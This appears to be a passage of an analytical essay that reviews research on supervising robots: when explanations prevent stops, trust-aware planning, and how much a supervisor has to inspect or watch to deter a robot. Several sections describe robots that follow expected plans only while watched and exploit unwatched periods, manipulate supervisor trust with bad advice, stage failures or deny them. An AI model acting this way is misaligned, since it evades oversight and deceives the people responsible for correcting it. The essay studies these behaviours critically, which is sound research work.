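The experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people correct the intermediate judgements behind a model's answer. Participants made fewer corrections over time. Lay participants still corrected about two judgements per example where the model's judgements were wrong, so their total fell because they made fewer unnecessary corrections. In a group of experts, corrections fell sharply and stayed low when the explanations included a map of what had influenced the model. Without the map, corrections fell at first and then recovered, apparently because the experts were using them to find out how the model worked. A supervisor might likewise stop a robot partly to see what it does next, and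 a better explanation could make that unnecessary.

None of this gives a value for q, the chance that an explanation prevents a stop. To measure q, researchers would have to give supervisors a working stop button, explain the robot's surprising actions to only some of them, and include some faulty plans so that the researchers could count needed and unneeded stops separately.

### Attention, time and truth

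Following an explanation takes attention that the supervisor hoped to save by delegating the task. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) reviews several studies in which extra information made people perform worse when time was short. In one study, longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a reliable collision-avoidance system.

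One remedy is to let the supervisor ask for reasons. In a simulator study with 30 drivers, Taylor and colleagues compared an assistant that gave its reasons at once with one that announced what was happening and gave reasons only on request. Drivers found the on-request version more natural, but they always tried it second, so familiarity may have helped. With this approach, a supervisor with a stop button may press it before she thinks to ask. A short explanation before a surprising turn, with more detail on request, seems a sensible compromise.

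Explanations are harder to time well when the robot moves fast. In the study by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, drivers needed about 3.5 seconds to choose well, and a spoken sentence can use up most of that. A robot that plans its route in advance can use model reconciliation to explain it in advance, but a car that swerves to avoid a child can't explain the swerve beforehand. It can only tell the driver ahead of time how it behaves in emergencies, and she may not remember when one happens.

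The most serious limit is that an explanation can persuade without being true. Model reconciliation brings the supervisor's model closer to the robot's, so if the robot's map is wrong, reconciliation passes the mistake on to the one person who might have caught it. This can happen without any deception, for example when the robot reports that a passage is open because its sensor has missed a glass door. Even explanations with no useful content can have positive effects on people, according to research cited by Omeiza and colleagues.

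An explanation should reassure the supervisor less if a failing robot could have given the same one. In the earlier example, 60 failing robots and 95 working ones made a baffling turn, so the chance of failure was 39%. Suppose all 95 working robots can explain the turn. If 19 of the failing ones can give an equally convincing explanation, the chance of failure after hearing it is 19/114, or 1/6, which is the threshold for stopping. The explanation should therefore change her decision only if fewer than about a third of failing robots could match it.

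A robot can make its explanations harder to match by including something the supervisor can check. If it says the passage is open, it can include a current photograph of the passage, which might show her the glass door. The robot can also tell her where it is unsure. *Robots That Know What to Ask* takes this approach to teaching.

In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the task feature it has not understood, such as a nearby person or a laptop, then asks someone to demonstrate the right movement.

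## How earned trust gives the robot more freedom

A supervisor who has seen a robot succeed many times may let it make a surprising move without asking for a reason, so the robot doesn't have to take a detour. This trust takes time to build, so the robot has to plan over a series of tasks instead of one at a time.

### The wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm cleared a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reached for an object, a person could let it continue or pick up the object herself. The arm could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced people stopped it from taking the glass because they were afraid the arm would break it.

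The team earned points for each object. The last column applies the earlier threshold for a stop to these points.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Stepping in pays if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never pays |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who thinks the arm has a 30% chance of dropping anything it picks up should leave the bottles and the can to the arm but pick up the glass herself.

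### Trust as a hidden variable

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a hidden variable that the robot estimates from what it can see. Trust runs from 1 to 7, and the robot keeps a probability for each level. The higher levels become more likely when the person lets it take the glass, and the lower levels become more likely when she steps in. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden.

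To build the model, the researchers showed videos of the arm to people online. At each object, the viewers chose whether to step in and then rated their trust. The 222 usable records supplied the two parts of the model. The first describes how trust changes:

new trust = a × old trust + b + random noise.

The values of a and b depend on what has just happened. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly, so an unneeded stop also deprives the robot of a chance to earn trust.

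The second part converts trust into the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with each object, and then into a decision:

probability of letting the robot continue = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the number of points she expects on average if she does. If she thinks the arm succeeds half the time, x is −3 for the glass and 0.5 for a bottle, so she lets it take the glass 5% of the time and a bottle 62% of the time. If she thinks it succeeds 90% of the time, the figures are 86% and 71%. Extra trust makes far more difference to what happens with the glass.

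This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust, and it had more adjustable parameters, so the fit alone is weak evidence that estimating trust helps a robot predict interventions.

### Safer objects first

A robot that ignores trust takes the glass first because it is worth the most points. The trust-aware robot takes the bottles first, then the can, then the glass. People tend to let it take the bottles even when they trust it little, and each success makes them more likely to let it take the glass later. The glass is still worth 3 points at the end, so the robot loses almost nothing by waiting. It gives up much less to build trust here than in the coffee example, where every conforming delivery takes 6 extra steps.

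Chen and colleagues compared the two robots online, where people watched videos, and in a laboratory with a real arm. The arm always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary.

| Experiment | Participants | Drop in interventions, can | Drop in interventions, glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos | 201 | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot | 20 | 100% | 71% |

The trust-aware teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 with the real arm).

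Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers suggest that early successes count for more, so a robot that took the glass first gained a lot of trust from the people who let it. The trust-aware robot still benefited from earning trust before it reached for the glass.

They did not test a robot that took the safest objects first without estimating anything. The results are therefore better evidence for taking the safest objects first than for estimating trust.

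### Trust levels and the choice of plan

The people clearing the table saw the robot's every move, and trust made them less likely to stop a risky one. Trust can also make a supervisor watch less often, the effect Zahedi and colleagues focus on.

The model has a few trust levels (four in the tests), each with its own monitoring rate and its own task. The robot knows the current level, for example because it has asked the supervisor. Before each task, it chooses the optimal plan, the explicable plan or a compromise between them. The tests include only the optimal and explicable plans.

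If the robot follows a perfectly explicable plan, trust rises by one level. If it follows any other plan, one of three things happens:

- Trust rises by one level with probability 1 − w.
- Trust stays the same with probability w × P.
- Trust falls by one level with probability w × (1 − P).

Here w is the monitoring rate at the current level, and P is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for plans closer to the expected one. The first probability applies when the supervisor did not watch and learns only that the robot reached its goal. The other two apply when the supervisor watched. In the tests, P was 0 for the optimal plan, so anyone who saw that plan lost trust. At the highest level, trust cannot rise, so the first two probabilities add up to the chance of staying there.

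The robot minimises the total expected cost of all its tasks, but gives later costs less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the cost of the next task by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. When γ is near 0, the robot considers little beyond the current task, and when γ is near 1, later tasks count almost as much as the current one.

### Why the robot conforms first

Suppose the robot brings coffee at every trust level. With the earlier figures (a stop after 3 steps and a penalty of 20), the short route costs 6 + 17w on average. Zahedi and colleagues estimated the monitoring rates below from their participants.

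| Trust level | Monitoring rate | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.721 | 18.3 | 12 | Long |
| 2 | 0.638 | 16.8 | 12 | Long |
| 3 | 0.523 | 14.9 | 12 | Long |
| 4 (highest) | 0.233 | 10.0 | 12 | Short |

The robot takes the long route until trust reaches the highest level, then switches to the short one. When the supervisor next watches, she stops it and trust falls to level 3. One delivery by the long route restores it. Over many deliveries, this policy averages about 10.3 steps. Always taking the long route takes 12, and always taking the short route averages about 15.4 because trust stays low much of the time.

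In this example, the robot would make the same choices if it considered only the current delivery. The discount factor, γ, matters when the choice is closer. For example, a supervisor might have just two trust levels and watch 30% of the time at the low level and 5% at the high one. At the low level, the short route averages 11.1 steps, 0.9 fewer than the long route. But there is a 30% chance that she stops the robot and her trust stays low, which makes later deliveries take about 5 more steps in total, for an average loss of 1.5 steps. Because that loss comes later, the robot multiplies it by γ, so it should take the long route now if 1.5γ is greater than 0.9, or γ is above 0.6.

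Zahedi and colleagues varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor and the order of the tasks. Most settings produced the same policy, in which the robot used explicable plans at the two lowest trust levels and optimal plans at the two highest.

They also applied the model to the Mars rover, whose supervisor expects it to empty its store before each new sample. They assumed monitoring rates of 100%, 74%, 49% and 24% at the four trust levels. The rover's best policy was to do the unnecessary unloading at the first three levels and skip it at the fourth. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected discounted cost of 179.34, which is 57% lower than the 415.89 for a rover that always followed the explicable plan. No person took part in this test, so it shows only the reduction to expect if supervisors behave as the model assumes.

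### The user study

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students in computing or engineering. Each supervised one of four robots for ten rounds. One robot followed the trust-aware policy, one always followed the explicable plan, one always followed the optimal plan, and one chose between the two plans at random. After each round, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted the robot. Their answers gave a score between 0 and 1, which determined the next task.

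After the last round, mean trust was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.546 for the random one and 0.385 for the one that always followed the optimal plan. The trust-aware robot scored significantly higher than both the random robot (p = 0.032) and the optimal-plan robot (p = 0.0008). Trust rose fastest for the robot that always behaved as expected, but its lead over the trust-aware robot was not significant.

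A second test compared how much trust changed between the first and last rounds. By this measure, the advantage over the random robot was significant (p = 0.039), but the advantage over the always-optimal robot was not (p = 0.096).

The estimated monitoring rate fell from 0.721 at the lowest trust level to 0.233 at the highest, which fits the model's central assumption that people watch a trusted robot less. This does not establish that trust caused the drop. In the model, a supervisor who leaves the robot alone hears only about its successes, so watching less could itself increase trust. Some people may also be both more trusting and less inclined to watch than others, whatever the robot does.

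The researchers excluded anyone who had monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, because these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. But the policy is supposed to make people watch less, so this rule removes some of the people for whom the policy worked best. The published statistics imply that 52 of the 79 participants remained.

| Robot | Assigned | Apparently kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 |
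| Always explicable | 18 | 10 |
| Random | 20 | 11 |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 |

The analysis left out about a quarter of the trust-aware group and nearly half of the always-explicable group. The remaining participants in the two groups may therefore have differed in more than the robot they supervised, and it is hard to say which robot this favoured.

### Where the saving came from

The largest reported difference was in cost. The trust-aware robot's total averaged 156 units, while the always-explicable robot's averaged 3,170, mostly because of the 500-unit explicable plan in the fourth task.

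Participants saw the fourth task only when their trust was above 0.75, so the always-explicable robot had its highest costs because it had earned trust. If the fourth task had cost the same as the third (17 for the explicable plan and 8 for the optimal one), the trust-aware robot could have saved at most 9 units a round on its plans, or 90 over the study.

The statistics for this comparison are also inconsistent. Zahedi and colleagues report t = 9.63, but their printed means and standard deviations (4,044.63 for the always-explicable robot and 41.18 for the trust-aware one) give a t of about 2.4 or 3.2 with groups of 10 and 18, depending on the version of the test. Even with nobody excluded, t would be below 4.

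The larger standard deviation also looks wrong. Ten rounds at 500 units, plus about 3 per round for watching, add up to 5,030. If every participant's total was between 0 and 5,030 and the mean was 3,170, the standard deviation could not have been much above 2,500. A smaller standard deviation would give a larger t, so the t of 9.63 may be correct and the standard deviation a misprint. The trust-aware robot clearly led to lower totals on these tasks, but the printed figures do not show how strong the statistical evidence is.

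### Reading trust or building it

A trust-aware robot can benefit in two ways. It can estimate how likely the supervisor is to stop it and choose its next action accordingly, or it can accept a loss now to raise trust for later. In the experiments so far, the first may account for much of the benefit.

The policy in Zahedi and colleagues' study is one example. If a robot took one task at a time and compared the estimated monitoring rate with the break-even rate given earlier (0.12, 0.35 and 0.60 for the first three tasks, none for the fourth), it would conform on the first two tasks and take the optimal plan on the last two, as the trust-aware robot did.

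Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) found a similar pattern in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, where people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which had obstacles in front of them. It could try by itself or ask the supervisor to steer the arm, and the supervisor could interrupt any attempt. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing.

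The researchers estimated from the records of 33 people that supervisors let the robot try a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. Trust made almost no difference for easy objects.

An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average.

Allowing for interruptions, the expected score for trying falls to about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low. Asking for help is worth 1 point either way. Considering only the current object, the robot should therefore try when it is at least about 73% sure that trust is high, and ask otherwise. Mangalindan and colleagues also got a threshold of about 73% when they calculated the best policy over a long series of objects, so planning ahead made almost no difference.

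They then tested this policy with 18 other people. Its median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help (p = 0.0007), and people trusted it more afterwards. The study did not include a robot that asked for help with every hard object regardless of trust, so some of the benefit may have come simply from asking.

Their estimates also give a reason to doubt that the robot should start with easy work. When trust was low, a success with an easy object did nothing to restore it. A success with a hard object restored it about 64% of the time, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. Easy successes did raise trust in the table-clearing study, possibly because people there got their first impression of the arm from the bottles, while the supervisors in the later study had already lost trust.

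Better-timed alerts can help even when trust does not change. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a learned rule for timing alerts reduced workload and improved performance but made no significant difference to trust.

A robot can consider a person's trust when planning only if it can measure that trust without constant questionnaires. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) trained models to predict from people's body language how they would like a nearby robot to move. A robot could use these predictions to adjust its speed and its distance from a person, but the researchers have not yet tested this. The preferences also concern comfort at close range, which may not reliably predict whether a supervisor will press a stop button.

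### Manipulating trust

If a robot is better off when its supervisor stops watching, it benefits from her trust even if it doesn't deserve that trust. It could then choose its behaviour to influence her opinion of it.

A simulation shows how easily a reward can lead to this. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, modelled a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person's trust is a number between 0 and 1, and she follows the advice with that probability. In one version of the model, when she doesn't follow the advice, she does the opposite.

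Suppose her trust is 0.2 and the robot has detected a threat. She wears the gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. Bad advice therefore works better, and it also lowers her trust, which makes the next piece of bad advice even more effective. The simulation assumes that a failure changes trust twice as much as a success, so a robot that starts with moderate trust gains influence faster by losing trust than by earning it.

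To correct this, Guo, Shi and Yang gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice raised trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. The table shows the averages for a robot with accurate sensors. Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time.

| Starting trust | Bonus for raising trust | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | No | −798 | 0.60 |
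| 0.67 | Yes | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |

When trust started high, the bonus barely worsened the mission score. When trust started low, the bonus kept it from falling but made the score 8% worse, and trust ended little higher than it began. At the last site, the robot still gave bad advice to a person with low trust, because there were no later tasks where it could benefit from being honest.

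The manipulation disappeared when the simulated person responded to low trust by ignoring the robot and using her own judgement, because the robot could no longer exploit her distrust. The researchers cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test how people respond to a robot's advice.

A supervisor who can only stop the robot is more like the person who ignores it, so this robot would gain little from her distrust. The greater danger is that it would try to make her trust it too much. The bonus that Guo, Shi and Yang propose would make that problem worse, because it rewards gains in trust however much she already trusts the robot.

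A robot may also lower a person's trust to help the team. Chen and colleagues calculated what the table-clearing robot should do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would step in. If she did not, it estimated that her trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles. It then reached for the glass, which she was now more likely to take herself. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy designed to keep trust as high as possible.

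The result is a good argument against maximising trust, because the person was wrong to trust the robot with the glass. But the robot corrected her trust by staging failures that did not reflect its real ability with bottles. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm could not speak. A robot that could communicate might instead warn her that it would probably drop the glass.

The most effective way to protect trust is sometimes dishonest. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how different responses to a robot's failure affected trust, based on people's behaviour in an experiment. A long explanation was the best way to repair trust that was already low, but denying the failure was the best way to prevent a loss of trust. The researchers plan to use their model to develop a policy for managing trust. If that policy considered only trust and reliance, it could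 well have the robot deny its failures.

Trust can also conflict with the robot's goal. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the car always yields, the driver learns to block it. The paper's controller therefore makes the car less predictable when drivers start to take advantage of it, but rejects any manoeuvre whose estimated risk is too high. Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three versions of the self-driving car and rated each version out of 7.

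| Version | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Always easy to read | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Always hard to predict | 2 | 2 |

Drivers gave way to the switching version about as much as to the always unpredictable one, and significantly more than to the predictable one. These drivers were competing with the car for space rather than supervising it, but the study shows that a robot can have a practical reason to give up some trust.

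One way to restrict manipulation is to take trust out of the reward and set limits on it. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) write requirements for trust into the task. In their example, a car must visit three junctions in order without trust ever falling below 2 out of 7, and must finish with at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or higher. The lower limit would rule out the strategy of driving trust down. The final requirement would not stop the car from gaining more trust than it deserves. Preventing that would take an upper limit based on the car's actual reliability.

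In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose a shift from repairing trust to "trust satisficing". Satisficing means aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible, which would at least remove the reason to keep raising trust indefinitely.

In the coffee example, limiting how much the supervisor trusts the robot does not address what her trust is based on. The robot earns her trust by taking the long route in front of her, then uses it to take the short route when she is not looking. She could watch a hundred deliveries by the long route and still not know whether the short passage is open. The robot could instead report its route after each unwatched delivery. She might watch more closely for a while, but any trust she then gained would be based on the behaviour she was being asked to allow.

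## How much a supervisor needs to watch

The supervisor chooses the monitoring rate that the robot has to plan around. She has good reason to keep it low, because she cannot do her own work while she is watching a robot.

### When other work pays better

In the 2023 user study by Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, a participant who labelled images instead of watching kept those 100 points whatever the robot did, on top of the usual 100 for a success or −200 for a failure. If p is again her estimate of the chance of failure, labelling images is worth an average of

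100 + 100(1 − p) − 200p = 200 − 300p.

Now suppose she watches with perfect judgement, so that she stops every robot that would fail, for 50 points, and no others. Watching is then worth

100(1 − p) + 50p = 100 − 50p.

Watching the robot do a task loses the supervisor 100 points she could have earned by labeling images, and each failure she prevents is worth 250 points. The two choices are therefore equal when p is 0.4, or 2 prevented failures in every 5 tasks. Below that, she should label images.

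In the same study, the threshold for stopping a robot was only 1/6, lower than the threshold for watching one. A supervisor who puts the chance of failure at 0.3 should therefore not watch the robot. But if she is already watching and cannot tell whether a strange move is sound, she should stop the robot.

No supervisor has perfect judgement, and her mistakes make watching less useful, which raises the threshold. If she catches every faulty plan she sees but also stops a share f of the sound ones, the threshold is (2 + f)/(5 + f). If she stops no sound plans but catches only a share c of the faulty ones, it is 0.4/c.

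| How well she judges | Watching pays if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.40 |
| Stops half of the sound plans | 0.45 |
| Stops every plan | 0.50 |
| Misses 1 fault in 5 | 0.50 |
| Misses half of the faults | 0.80 |
| Misses more than 3 faults in 5 | Never pays |

Unneeded stops have little effect on the threshold because each one loses only 50 points, but missed faults have a much larger effect. Under these payoffs, a supervisor who catches fewer than 40% of faults should not watch at all, even if she is sure the robot will fail.

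The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a failure lost 2,000 points instead of 200, a supervisor with perfect judgement should watch whenever she thought the chance of failure was above about 5%.

In this calculation, the chance of failure is the same whether or not she watches, so her best policy is to watch every task if p is above the threshold and none if it is below. Watching only some of the time makes sense if the robot behaves differently when it might be seen.

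### A robot that does not know its supervisor

*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) analyses such a robot using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. The robot works for supervisors who have different ideas of what is safe. It knows the range of possible views but not which one its current supervisor holds.

The robot can make either a less efficient plan that every possible supervisor would accept or a more efficient one that only some would accept. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring an employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. Every supervisor would accept two trips along a long corridor, but it is more efficient to carry both items on one tray. One type of supervisor sees nothing wrong with the tray, while the other thinks the coffee could spill and ruin the parcel.

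The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. If she sees a plan she considers unsafe, she stops it. The table gives the costs for the type of supervisor who objects to the tray.

| Supervisor's choice | Robot's cost, cheap plan | Robot's cost, accepted plan | Her cost, cheap plan | Her cost, accepted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects the plan | 23.54 | 17.80 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
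| Watches the work | 26.54 | 17.80 | 9.50 | 8.00 |
| Does neither | 13.54 | 17.80 | 20.00 | 0 |

The robot's costs cover making the plan, carrying it out and a penalty of 20 if the supervisor stops it. A robot stopped at inspection has done no work, while one stopped partway through the plan has wasted 3 units. The supervisor's costs cover her time and the inconvenience of a stop. Her worst outcome, with a cost of 20, is a low-cost plan that runs to the end without her knowledge, because she is responsible for a broken rule that she did not notice.

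### Why no fixed pair of choices lasts

If the supervisor does neither, the robot uses the tray, because 13.54 is less than 17.80. She would then do better to inspect, which would reduce her loss from 20 to 1.84. Once she inspects every plan, the robot does better to make two trips. But if it always makes two trips, her inspections never find anything, and she can reduce her loss by 0.95 a task by stopping them. The robot then goes back to using the tray.

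A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices that neither side would want to change. This game has one only when the supervisor doesn't mind the tray, in which case the robot uses it and she gets on with her work.

When no fixed pair of choices is stable, the usual solution is for both sides to choose at random, with probabilities set so that neither can gain by changing. With these costs, and if inspection is the only form of monitoring, the robot would use the tray on about 5% of tasks, just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. Sengupta and colleagues reject this solution because a supervisor who is responsible for safety can hardly accept a robot that deliberately breaks her rule 1 time in 20. In their solution, only the supervisor chooses at random.

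### The trust boundary

Let q<sub>N</sub> be the share of tasks she leaves unwatched and q<sub>E</sub> the share on which she watches the robot at work. She inspects the plan on the rest. The cheap plan then costs the robot an average of

23.54(1 − q<sub>N</sub> − q<sub>E</sub>) + 26.54q<sub>E</sub> + 13.54q<sub>N</sub> = 23.54 + 3q<sub>E</sub> − 10q<sub>N</sub>.

The robot keeps to the accepted plan as long as this is more than 17.80, or in other words as long as

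10q<sub>N</sub> − 3q<sub>E</sub> < 5.74.

The trust boundary is the line where the two sides are equal. If the supervisor only inspects plans, q<sub>E</sub> is 0 and she has to inspect the plans for about 43% of tasks. If she only watches the work, she has to watch about 33% of tasks. Watching deters the robot slightly more than inspecting plans does, because the robot has wasted some effort by the time she stops it.

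This is the same break-even point that determined when the coffee robot should take the long route. In that example, the robot chose its plan based on a fixed monitoring rate, but now the supervisor sets the rate so that the robot will choose the plan she wants.

For this to work, the robot has to believe that she will keep inspecting at this rate, and she has to actually do it. The inspections will seem like a waste of time because each one turns up the accepted plan, but if she stopped, the robot would go back to using the tray. The robot also must not be able to predict which tasks she will check. If she inspects 43% of plans by checking everything in the morning and nothing after lunch, the robot will make two trips in the morning and use the tray in the afternoon.

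### Inspecting or watching

The supervisor has to inspect more often than watch, but each inspection takes far less effort. The table shows how much effort the supervisor spends per task if the robot keeps to the accepted plan.

| Monitoring | Share of tasks | Her average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects at the boundary | 43% | 0.40 |
| Inspects every plan | 100% | 0.95 |
| Watches at the boundary | 33% | 2.62 |
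| Watches every task | 100% | 8.00 |

Even inspecting every plan has a much lower cost for her than watching a third of the work. The exact ratio means little, because the researchers set the cost of inspection in proportion to the time a computer took to make the plan, about a fifth of a second, and a plan that is quick to compute may be slow to check. But the conclusion is fairly robust. With the other figures unchanged, inspecting at the boundary has the lower cost until the cost of one inspection reaches about 6, three-quarters of the cost of watching the whole job.

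When a supervisor inspects a robot's plan, she relies on the robot to follow it. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot does not lie and cannot switch plans once it has started. If a robot in a damaged building finds a passage blocked and has to change its route, it may not carry out the plan she approved.

Inspecting right at the boundary is also risky. If she inspects 40% of plans instead of 43%, the robot switches to the tray every time, and her average cost jumps from 0.40 to about 12.7. Inspecting half of the plans costs only 0.48. Unless she knows the robot's costs exactly, she should inspect well above the boundary rate.

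A more basic problem is that the 43% and 33% figures assume the robot knows its supervisor objects to the tray, when the premise of the game is that it does not know. Suppose it thinks the two types of supervisor are equally likely and that both monitor at the same rate. It then expects a monitored tray to be stopped only half of the time, so monitoring deters it half as much. A supervisor who objects would have to inspect about 85% of plans, or watch about 66% of the work, to keep the robot to two trips. If more than about 57% of supervisors accept the tray, inspecting every plan is not enough to deter the robot, and she has to rely on catching the tray each time.

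### How people divide their time

Sengupta and colleagues tested how much people choose to monitor a robot without help. They asked 32 graduate engineering students to imagine supervising the delivery robot for an hour and to divide that hour between monitoring it and grading exam papers for pay. The instructions gave the payoffs and warned that the robot might choose the riskier plan if students supervised it too little. The best choice was to monitor for 32.7% of the hour, or just under 20 minutes.

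On the first of five trials, 18 students monitored too much, 9 monitored too little and 5 came close to the best choice. The 9 who monitored too little hoped to earn more from grading, but the robot took the risky plan and they ended up with less. The students saw their results after each trial, and by the last two trials, few spent less than a quarter or more than about three-quarters of the hour monitoring.

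The participants' choices moved towards the optimum but did not reach it. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati report in a later version of the work, *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019, revised 2022), that choices on the final trial still differed significantly from the best one (p = 0.0052). Fifteen students did well on average but kept experimenting with less monitoring, and sometimes lost heavily when the robot took the risky plan.

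The later version adds an experiment with 26 students, who watched the robot one step at a time over seven rounds. They could leave at any step to label images for points. Half were advised to watch at least 10 steps, and the other half had to work out for themselves how long to watch. The accepted plan had 29 steps, so each extra step of watching lost them about 7 points from labelling, while stopping too soon lost them 200.

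The two groups watched for significantly different lengths of time (p = 0.0145). In the last round, the students without a recommendation were still significantly off the optimum (p = 0.004), while those with one were not (p = 0.279). With 13 people in each group, the advised students may still have been off the optimum by an amount too small to detect. Since the researchers had told these students the optimum, the experiment mainly shows that people will follow such advice.

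These payoffs also make it hard to call the cautious students irrational. Someone who is unsure where the boundary lies gives up about 70 points by watching 10 extra steps, which is reasonable if she thinks she is likely enough to lose 200 otherwise. The 18 students who monitored too much on their first trial may have reasoned this way.

In the first experiment, a share of an hour is not quite the same as a chance of being watched, because a robot that could see when a student had started grading would wait until then. The researchers used shares of time because people find probabilities hard to interpret, and the robot in the experiment responded only to the total time.

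### Do the robot's interests differ?

The game depends on the robot preferring a plan that its supervisor would reject. Sengupta and colleagues accept that robots have no human motives such as laziness, but argue that a robot's preferences can still differ from a particular supervisor's, because it may have other jobs to do or other supervisors to satisfy. In the later version, Zahedi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car hired out by a ride-sharing company. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, while its passenger wants to avoid hilly roads.

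These cases are plausible, and it is right to treat monitoring as a deterrent in them. The delivery example is less convincing. Both the robot and the supervisor want the coffee and the parcel to arrive, but they disagree about whether the tray is safe. The supervisor loses 20 whenever the robot uses the tray without her knowledge, even if nothing spills.

If she incurred the cost of 20 only when coffee ruined the parcel, whether she should monitor would depend on how often that happened. Leaving the robot alone would cost her 20 times the chance of a spill, while inspecting at the boundary costs 0.40. She should therefore stop monitoring if the tray causes a spill on fewer than about 1 in 50 deliveries. She might well not know the true rate, but then finding it out would be worth more to her than another year of inspections.

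A supervisor who watches the coffee robot more than 35% of the time keeps it on the long route, which she considers safe, even though the short one is open. She uses her own time to make every delivery take twice as long. This still counts as success by the logic of the trust boundary, which is the amount of monitoring she needs to get the plan she wants, whether or not she should want it.

When the robot's interests do differ from the supervisor's, monitoring is only one way to get the robot to follow the supervisor's rule. The required inspection rate depends on the penalty for being stopped, which a designer may be able to raise. Inspecting about 11% of plans would be enough if the penalty were 50 instead of 20, and about 5% if it were 100. A designer who can set the penalty could also write the supervisor's rule into the robot's task, which would make deterrence unnecessary.

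Telling the robot which type of supervisor it has seems simpler still. Zahedi and colleagues reply that this needs two-way communication, because the robot must be able to identify conflicting rules and explain its reasons to the supervisor. That is a fair point about a robot that answers to several people, but it seems a small obstacle when the only question is whether the robot may carry coffee and parcels on the same tray.

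Trust that a robot has earned is also more dangerous when its interests differ from its supervisor's. Both versions of the work end with the possibility that a robot behaves well until its supervisor stops monitoring it, then takes advantage of her when the stakes are high. If her monitoring rate fell to 23%, the 2023 study's estimate for the highest trust level, it would be below the 33% needed here. A supervisor who monitors to deter the robot therefore has to keep monitoring, however well it has behaved.

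### Approval and interruption in a coding agent

The students in these experiments supervised imaginary robots for a few minutes. There is now data on people who spend months supervising software agents that do real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind the pattern mentioned earlier, in which experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved fewer steps but interrupted more. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but could switch to automatic approval.

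People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

In the game's terms, new users inspect each action before it happens. Experienced users more often let the agent start and step in if they see a problem. Anthropic describes this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of oversight. But the figures measure only approvals and interruptions, so we can't tell from them whether a user who never interrupts the agent is following every line or not watching.

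The models of trust in the previous section assume that a supervisor who trusts a robot more watches it less and stops it less. The rise in interruptions conflicts with that assumption, although automatic approval fits it. But if experienced users interrupt more only because they no longer check each step beforehand, the total number of times they step in may not have risen. They may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more correction. If those tasks take longer, users have more time to interrupt each turn.

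The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but more than 9 in 10 turns were still uninterrupted.

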